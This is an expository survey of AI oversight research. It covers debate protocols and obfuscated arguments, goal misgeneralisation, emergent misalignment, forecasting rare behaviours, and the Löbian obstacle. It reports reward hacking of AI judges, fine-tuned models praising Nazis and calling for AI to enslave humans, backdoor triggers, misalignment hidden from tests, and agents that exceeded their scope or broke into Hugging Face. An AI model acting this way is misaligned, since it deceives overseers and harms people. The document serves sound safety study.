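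*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system point out flaws in the first one's answer. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of objections, so the judge doesn't have to hear every argument about every destination.

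A small game shows why one line might be enough. Suppose two players alternate for eight moves, with ten choices at each move, so that the game can end in 10⁸, or 100 million, ways. Alice claims that the first player can force a win, and Bob denies it. In symbols, her claim is

$$\exists x_1 \forall x_2 \exists x_3 \forall x_4 \exists x_5 \forall x_6 \exists x_7 \forall x_8 \; H(x_1, \ldots, x_8)$$

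which means that there is a first move such that, whatever the reply, there is a third move, and so on, until *H*, the judge, finds that the first player has won. Alice and Bob settle the matter by playing the game. If her claim is true, she has a winning move at each of her four turns whatever Bob does. If it is false, he has a refutation at each of his. With perfect play, one path of eight moves therefore gives the same answer as all 100 million endings. Without an opponent, Alice would have to show that her strategy beats every possible series of replies, and the judge would have to look at 10,000 endings.

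How far a debate's result can be trusted depends on how well the debaters play. Suppose that Alice's claim is false, but Bob has only one good reply at each of his four turns and Alice takes advantage of any slip. If he finds the right reply 90% of the time, he gets all four right in only 66% of games, so Alice wins the other 34%. Similarly, if two copies of a chess engine play on from a disputed move, the result is evidence about the move but doesn't prove that it was best, because neither copy plays perfectly. Irving and colleagues rest their case on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

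"AI Safety via Debate" proves that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE with a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. For example, one debater, Alice, might state how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰, which is about a trillion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. Together these imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and the other debater, Bob, says which. They keep halving the disputed range until, after 40 halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

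Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", since they don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. Even debaters with unlimited computing power couldn't use this method to verify AIXI's policy, because that policy is incomputable and every problem in PSPACE is computable.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

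Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The honest debater uses an easy, reliable test to show that the number is not prime, so it must have smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater replies that it has no such factor below some number *X* and none above *X*, so it has none at all. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always say which one could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, since the judge might see that the honest proof is much easier to check for mistakes. They found no such clue in the physics arguments.

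Their recipe for an obfuscated argument is fairly general. The dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the subclaim supports her answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, she is either defending something true or relying on enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

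The judge can't reject every argument that the other side says contains an unidentified error, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument. Examining a few steps at random doesn't help much either. If an argument branches like the eight-move game and only one of its 100 million endings is wrong, a randomly chosen path has a one in 100 million chance of reaching the error.

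Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust debate only for conclusions that the honest debater has enough computing power to verify. This excludes a lot of real knowledge. For example, long experience may give a human expert good reason to be 90% confident of something, even if the expert can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

### Debates with limited debaters

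*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her entire argument. Bob then points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that the honest side can win with little more computation than the reasoning itself takes, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. If people's judgements vary, that number grows with the square of the conclusion's sensitivity to small changes in them.

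One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study alone, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them agree that it is flawed.

The paper describes its results as covering any problem whose solutions people could verify through "extremely extensive human reflection". That sounds close to what an overseer would approve of after thinking for a very long time, except that the reflection must be something that can be written down as steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written steps can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and leave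 open what happens if people consistently judge some steps wrongly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that nobody writes out in full, but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from that subclaim. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains very little. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, because Alice can't find it either and so can't exploit it.

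They prove that an honest Alice can win if she can answer all of her own subclaims and her argument is stable. A step in an argument is stable with parameter ρ if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing that majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs ten subclaims all to be true, a single error is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 10.

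In an argument with ten subclaims at each of eight levels, ordinary debate might need about 10⁸ training debates to catch the flaw once. With ρ = 4, the new protocol would need on the order of 4⁸, or about 65,000, to give a useful signal. With ρ = 10, it has no advantage. Bob's allowed computing power in the theorem also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. For ten subclaims this is about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments that split into a few subclaims at each step.

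If Alice's argument is unstable, she loses on average even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as an error on the side of safety and suggest that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with proofs that a computer can check. Their guarantee concerns average payoffs, so the judge may still get individual questions wrong. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem incorrect, and the July 2026 version corrects this. The result reduces the threat of obfuscation to one class of arguments, but that class excludes many of the long, delicate arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano.

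A newer theorem, from *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), limits how much of a debate the judge has to read. If the debate is about a calculation by a circuit with *s* logic gates, the judge needs to read at most about log₂ *s* + 3 bits. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. With 134 million gates, the judge reads 27 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check it. The debaters in this model again have unlimited computing power. The 30-bit figure also doesn't indicate how long a person would need to understand a disputed step in a plan about malaria.

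### Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers can score a debate only if they know the right answer, so they test debate on questions that somebody can already answer. In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge and showed it only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents arguing for different digits chose which pixels it saw.

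Debates in words have had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker language models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Because they tested only five pairings, they treat these conditions as a hypothesis.

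In these tests, the benefit came from a single criticism, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) drops the contest because it demands too much of a weak judge. Instead, the two sides cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify.

People may gain more from debate than weak AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for either statement, didn't help. Among the AI judges, debate raised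 GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the fall was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The debaters in these experiments had not been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as its reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to criticise solutions, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. A weaker judge led to faster cheating, but an extra round of debate could compensate for this, so rebuttals may be more useful in training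 than they were in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long ones. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain its criticisms. Kenton and colleagues could measure the judge's accuracy because they had kept the correct answers. The ministry with the malaria programme would have no such answers, and might not notice that one side had learned to win whether or not it was right.

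## How well the behaviour of trained models can be forecast

Training rewarded Kenton and colleagues' critic for winning debates by writing at length, which nobody had asked it to do. Training is a source of unpredictability because many policies fit the same training data but differ outside it. Suppose a system has to answer yes or no in 20 situations, and its training covers 15 of them. There are 2⁵ = 32 policies that give the right answer in all 15 but differ on the other five. A language model meets vastly more situations than any training set covers. The network's design and everything it learned earlier favour some of the fitting policies over others, but engineers can't yet reliably predict which one training will produce, even when the system is no cleverer than they are.

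### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent that pursued the coin and an agent that just ran to the end would have earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents tended to miss it and run to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps the skills it learned in training but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

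An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it. Someone who saw only the 59% figure might reasonably have thought that the agent was trying to get the coin and wasn't very good at it.

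The problem was easy to fix once people knew about it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that if the coin's position varied within just the rightmost fifth of the training levels, the agent could later handle coins anywhere. But the designers had to know to vary the coin's position. Nobody could list all such coincidences in a large language model's training data.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model to a narrower job. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, reported the results of fine-tuning GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time. They trained it on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them.

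Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an experiment by researchers who were studying whether models can report their own tendencies. They asked a model trained on sloppy code to rate the security of its code and its own alignment out of 100. It gave its code 15 and its alignment 40, and the alignment score led them to look further. The model refused to provide a recipe for napalm, but it gave alarming answers to harmless questions. It suggested dangerous activities to people who said they were bored, praised the Nazis, and said that AI should enslave humans.

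About 20% of the answers that GPT-4o gave to a selection of questions after being fine-tuned to write insecure code were clearly misaligned, as were 5.9% of its answers to a larger set. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. After the same fine-tuning, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them less often, and GPT-4o mini gave them only when the question asked for code. The effect, which Betley's team named emergent misalignment, also appeared in open models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

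The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that a control model fine-tuned on the same requests with secure code stayed aligned. So did a model fine-tuned on the same insecure answers when users had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. The model fine-tuned on insecure code without the educational context refused harmful requests much more often than a model trained to accept them, so fine-tuning had not simply removed its safeguards.

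There is also some direct evidence that researchers didn't expect this. Betley called it "a totally accidental finding". Before publishing, his team asked AI safety researchers how surprising they would find various experimental results. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. A survey taken beforehand is better evidence than later recollections, since results often look obvious once people know them.

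### Predicting the effect once it is known

Emergent misalignment surprised researchers in 2025, but it may still be predictable, and researchers have since looked for its causes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, whereas correct advice didn't. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers had the same effect, even though the reward is only a number and gives the model no examples of bad behaviour to copy.

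Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, on GPT-4o. From 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The top one responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that a model learns many personas from the text it first trains on, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the personas that would give such answers, which also behave badly in other ways.

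Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously aligned models.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of evil personas makes the effect seem more mysterious than it is. They tried to predict which prompts would bring out the worst answers, using only the model as it was before fine-tuning. For each prompt *x*, they calculated a distance

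$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(h(x),\, c)$$

where *h*(*x*) is the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt and *c* is the average of that activity over the training prompts. A small distance means that the model represents *x* much as it represents the examples it is about to learn from.

After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew out more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order. For the same models before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07. Misalignment also fell by an average of 52.5% when Li and colleagues rewrote the training examples from advice to code, or from code to advice, while keeping the content the same.

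This is a forecast, because the distance is available before fine-tuning begins, but it has limits. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network that gave the best correlation. The figure of −0.73 also comes from their main set of prompts, which they had filtered to keep those a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. The method ranks prompts by how badly the model will respond to them, so Betley's team couldn't have used it to predict that a model trained on insecure code would become malicious at all.

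The two explanations may be partly compatible, since one concerns what kind of behaviour spreads and the other concerns where it spreads. But Li and colleagues have evidence against the simplest version of the persona account, in which the whole model switches character. When they prompted a model to play an evil character, distance from the training data made no difference.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variation in its alignment scores afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found none that taught the narrow task equally well while doing meaningfully less harm elsewhere.

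### How robust the effect is

Emergent misalignment is hard to forecast partly because people don't agree on how to measure it. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data about unusual tastes. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological ones, compared with 4.01% in an earlier experiment with insecure code. So malicious training data isn't necessary, at least for rates this low, and a developer who removed every harmful example from a dataset might still get the effect.

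Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment with as few as 120 examples of secure code, which left a misalignment rate of 0.1%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw something similar in a smaller open model. Forty examples of good financial advice restored its alignment, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time. This shows that a developer could easily mistake a side effect of answer length for restored alignment, though it doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' result for GPT-4o, which used different data.

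The largest comparison so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out test questions from the same field as the training data. If a model showed some behaviour at a rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, they measured the change as

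$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

which is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the model used up. For example, a rise in deception from 60% to 77% gives a Δ of about 0.43.

Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no change. Ministral-3-14B's high score may partly reflect lost ability, because the model also got worse at ordinary tasks. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero score may have a technical cause, because the fine-tuning method was applied to only part of its unusual architecture.

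Domingues and colleagues also asked the eight questions that Betley's team had used. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0% of the time on average, although their discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the Δ scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate of misaligned answers to these questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The questions could give a developer a fair idea of how much a model had changed overall, but not of which behaviours had become more likely.

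### Consistent and erratic errors

A model that gives malicious answers a fifth of the time gives acceptable ones the rest of the time, often to the same question. Someone trying to forecast its behaviour needs to know whether its failures point in one direction or are scattered. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

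$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 10, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

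The idea grew out of a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper. He argued that more intelligent things tend to be more of a "hot mess", meaning their behaviour is harder to describe as pursuing a single goal. He had asked acquaintances to rank animals, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and others to rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent, but only six people judged coherence, and their rankings differed widely.

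The 2026 paper by Hägele and colleagues used measurements instead of opinions. They usually asked each model each question at least 30 times. The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems with automatic tests, and questions about how an AI should behave in safety-related situations. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of numbers.

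Errors became more erratic as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because hard questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were considerably more incoherent than those with less, although they were about equally accurate. The extra reasoning may not have caused the incoherence, though, since a model may reason for longer because it is already off track. When the researchers gave the models a larger budget for reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

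On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions they were about as incoherent or more so, though this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster with size. The networks seemed to learn which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

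Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure, incoherence, gives this less support than it might appear to, because it is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance. If a small model has a total error of 100, of which 40 is variance, and a large model has a total error of 10, of which 6 is variance, incoherence rises from 40% to 60%, even though the large model is less erratic in absolute terms and its bias has fallen from 60 to 4.

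A more serious objection is that the tasks had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for these tasks matched reasonably well with what people wanted. Where the objective is wrong, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will more reliably do what it was trained to do. They therefore see their results as a reason to work harder on getting objectives right. The experiments can't show how often a future system will have a wrong aim, because they weren't designed to give models one.

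An erratic system can still be harmful. People and governments often contradict themselves and yet do enormous damage. An agent with a stable goal might also vary its methods widely, so measuring its individual steps could make it look more confused than it is.

### Two kinds of remedy

When a model's errors are erratic, its users can often reduce them by asking more than once. If it gives a bad answer 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, the majority of five attempts will be bad about 6% of the time. But if it gives the same bad answer 80% of the time, the majority will be bad about 94% of the time. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same.

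Voting works well for questions but less well for actions, because an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email usually can't go back and try four more times. If an agent acts erratically, developers can limit what it can do, add checks before irreversible steps, and provide a way to stop it early.

None of this corrects a consistently wrong aim. A hundred copies of the CoinRun agent would all run past the coin, so a vote among them would give the same result. The designers have to change the training data or the objective, but first they have to discover that the aim is wrong. That may be difficult because a wrong aim needn't cause any errors until the situation changes, whereas an erratic fault will usually turn up if someone repeats the same test often enough.

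### From thousands of tests to millions of uses

"Often enough" can be a very large number. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million queries. The chance that a developer sees it at least once in *n* independent tests is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

where *p* is the probability for each query. With 10,000 tests, that is about 1%. If people then use the model 100 million times, the behaviour will occur about 100 times.

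A developer who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, she would need about three million tests without a failure.

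Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from each test than whether a single answer shows the behaviour. They use the query's probability of producing the behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that has not produced the behaviour so far may have a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the developer can often calculate this from the model's probabilities for each word.

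Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues study how these grow as the number of queries rises. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like the highest flood in a century, suggests that for large *n*

$$-\log(-\log Q(n)) = \alpha \log n + \beta$$

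where α and β are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten most dangerous queries in the test set and then extend the line.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the formula holds, it will shrink by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5 for one query in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. That last query would have roughly a 1 in 2,400 chance of producing the behaviour. The developer could predict this from 1,000 queries, none of which had produced the behaviour.

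Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50. Underestimates are the worse mistake in a safety test, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the queries.

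They also forecast how often a model given various instructions would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that we may not be able to infer much about what a model would do as an agent from what it picks from two options.

A model can be risky even if no single query is likely to produce a harmful response. If 10,000 different queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. This is one reason developers can't rely only on finding and blocking the worst queries.

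The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. This assumption can fail if an attacker studies the model and adapts, or if ordinary users find new uses for it. The trend might also change beyond the largest set of queries that Jones and colleagues could check, which was at most a thousand times the size of the test set. They think the method could extend to billions of queries, but simulating that many would have been too expensive.

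The developer also has to say in advance which behaviour to look for. In January 2025, somebody could have used this method to forecast how often a coding model would write insecure code, but hardly anyone would have thought to forecast how often it would praise Hitler.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

A forecast from tests can fail even if the test questions are representative, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of a developer's 10,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,000 tests show how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. If the developer sees no failures, the 95% upper limit on the model's failure rate in ordinary use is about 3 in 1,000, rather than 3 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the tests put no limit on that rate. The developer usually won't know what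 share of the tests the model recognises, so she can't simply correct for it. Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries doesn't help either, because their probabilities come from the same tests.

Models can learn to behave well until a cue appears. In a 2025 experiment that The Decoder describes, Betley's team fine-tuned models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The models were strongly misaligned when the trigger was present but otherwise behaved normally. Domingues and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which some treatments for emergent misalignment only hid it, so the models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the context contained certain cues. The models in these studies did not have to recognise that they were being tested, but for a model that can, any sign of real use could serve as the trigger.

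Developers can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but an internal feature linked to villainous characters had become more active, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. In another experiment, the same feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. They note that they already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, which made the search much easier than for an unknown fault.

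Developers' tests in 2026 caught some cases of agents exceeding their authorised scope. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its scope (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). But tests gave no warning of the July incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

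## Approving a system without knowing its actions

A test shows only what a system did in the situations somebody tried. To approve a system for situations nobody has thought of, an overseer needs some other reason to trust it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of Deep Blue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Chess has far too many positions for its programmers to have stored a good reply to each one. If they had chosen all the moves themselves, the program would have played no better than they did. So they gave up the ability to predict its moves in exchange for good reason to believe that the moves would tend to steer the game towards a win.

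Bostrom and Yudkowsky call the criterion for Deep Blue's moves non-local, because it judges a move by its distant consequences. They contrast Deep Blue with a toaster, whose designer thinks about bread and heating elements and may not have considered what happens if someone puts a cloth in it. The designers of a general AI system can't think through every setting in which it will act, so they would have to define good behaviour as "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans". A toaster can't meet that definition, because it can't foresee the consequences of toasting anything.

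Promising that a system is safe without knowing what it will do can sound absurd. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an engineer who has no idea whether her airplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but promises that the design is very safe. Yet they can't see what other guarantee anyone could give for a general intelligence. To distinguish this guarantee from wishful thinking, they want a sound checking procedure, meaning one that never calls an AI safe unless it is. The procedure would have to check what the system is trying to do, since nobody can check what it does in every situation.

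Deep Blue's programmers wrote its objective themselves, had an exact definition of a win from the rules of chess, and could watch the program play as many games as they liked. The overseer of a trained model may have none of these advantages. Knowing the system's aim would remove the need to predict its actions, but the overseer has to find out what the aim is and whether it covers everything she cares about.

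### Proving a statement about every action

The overseer may itself be an AI system. Soares and Fallenstein think people might build a system that then rewrites itself or designs its successors. The safety of the final system would then depend on how well the first one reasons about the others. They compare a military drone with an AI general. Existing program verification methods could ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but a general running a whole war will come up with strategies that nobody expected.

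By Vinge's Principle, a parent agent can't list in advance what a smarter successor would do in each situation. Vingean reflection is the task of reasoning reliably about a smarter agent without such a list. Arbital explains that the successor's inputs, internal states and actions should appear only inside quantifiers, the logical phrases "for every" and "there is". If A is the parent, B is the successor it is thinking of building, and *b* is an action, A should try to prove

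$$\forall b\; (B \text{ does } b \rightarrow \text{Safe}(b)),$$

which means that any action B takes is safe. A can prove this without knowing a single action B will take.

Sometimes this is easy. If B is a chess program that picks its moves from a list of legal ones, A only has to verify the code that makes the list. But suppose that no quick check can establish whether an action is safe, so B, like A, acts only when it has found a proof of safety. Both use the same proof system, *T*. If □φ means "*T* proves φ", A might argue as follows:

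1. B's code allows it to do *b* only if *T* proves that *b* is safe, so if B does *b*, then □Safe(*b*).
2. If *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe, or □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*).
3. Therefore, if B does *b*, then *b* is safe, whatever *b* is.

A can establish the first step by reading B's code. A can't in general prove the second step, even though it seems just as harmless, since A already relies on *T* for its own decisions.

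### The Löbian obstacle

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any standard proof system *T* that includes basic arithmetic. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves", it states that

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

So *T* can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose that *T* proves □φ → φ. We can construct a sentence ψ that *T* proves equivalent to □ψ → φ, which means "if *T* proves ψ, then φ". Now reason inside *T*, and suppose that *T* proves ψ. Then *T* also proves the equivalent sentence □ψ → φ. It proves □ψ too, because it can verify its own proofs. Together these give a proof of φ, so φ is true by our starting assumption. We have now shown, inside *T*, that if *T* proves ψ, then φ. This is equivalent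 to ψ, so *T* proves ψ. *T* therefore proves □ψ, and so it proves φ.

A can therefore use step 2 for an action *b* only if it can already prove that *b* is safe. It would have to examine B's possible actions one by one, which is what it was trying to avoid. Adding step 2 to *T* as an axiom for every sentence, with □ still referring to the system A is using, would make *T* prove everything, including 0 = 1 and the safety of any action.

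A can't justify approving B in advance based on proofs B hasn't found yet, but this doesn't suggest that B is dangerous. If B later shows A a proof that a particular action is safe, A can check it line by line and accept it.

One way to avoid this problem is to give A a stronger proof system than B. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with the added axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₁ can approve a successor that uses *T*₀, but that successor can't approve another agent that uses *T*₀, so the chain stops there. If the first agent starts with *T*₁₀₀, built by repeating this step, the chain lasts for 100 generations, and each generation can prove less than the one before. A system that rewrote itself every night would reach the end of the chain in just over three months. Even an agent that trusted every finite level would have to give its successor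 a particular level, and a successor given level one million would have only a million generations left.

*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* objects that the problem is artificial. An agent that acts on a proof must already believe that its logic is sound, even though it can't prove this within the logic, and the same belief should cover other agents' proofs. People do seem to reason like this. But if A can use the belief when deciding whether to build B, A is in effect using a stronger system than the logic itself. It can then vouch for successors that use only the logic, but not for ones that use the belief in the same way, so any successor it approves must still use a weaker system than its own.

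### Tiling agents

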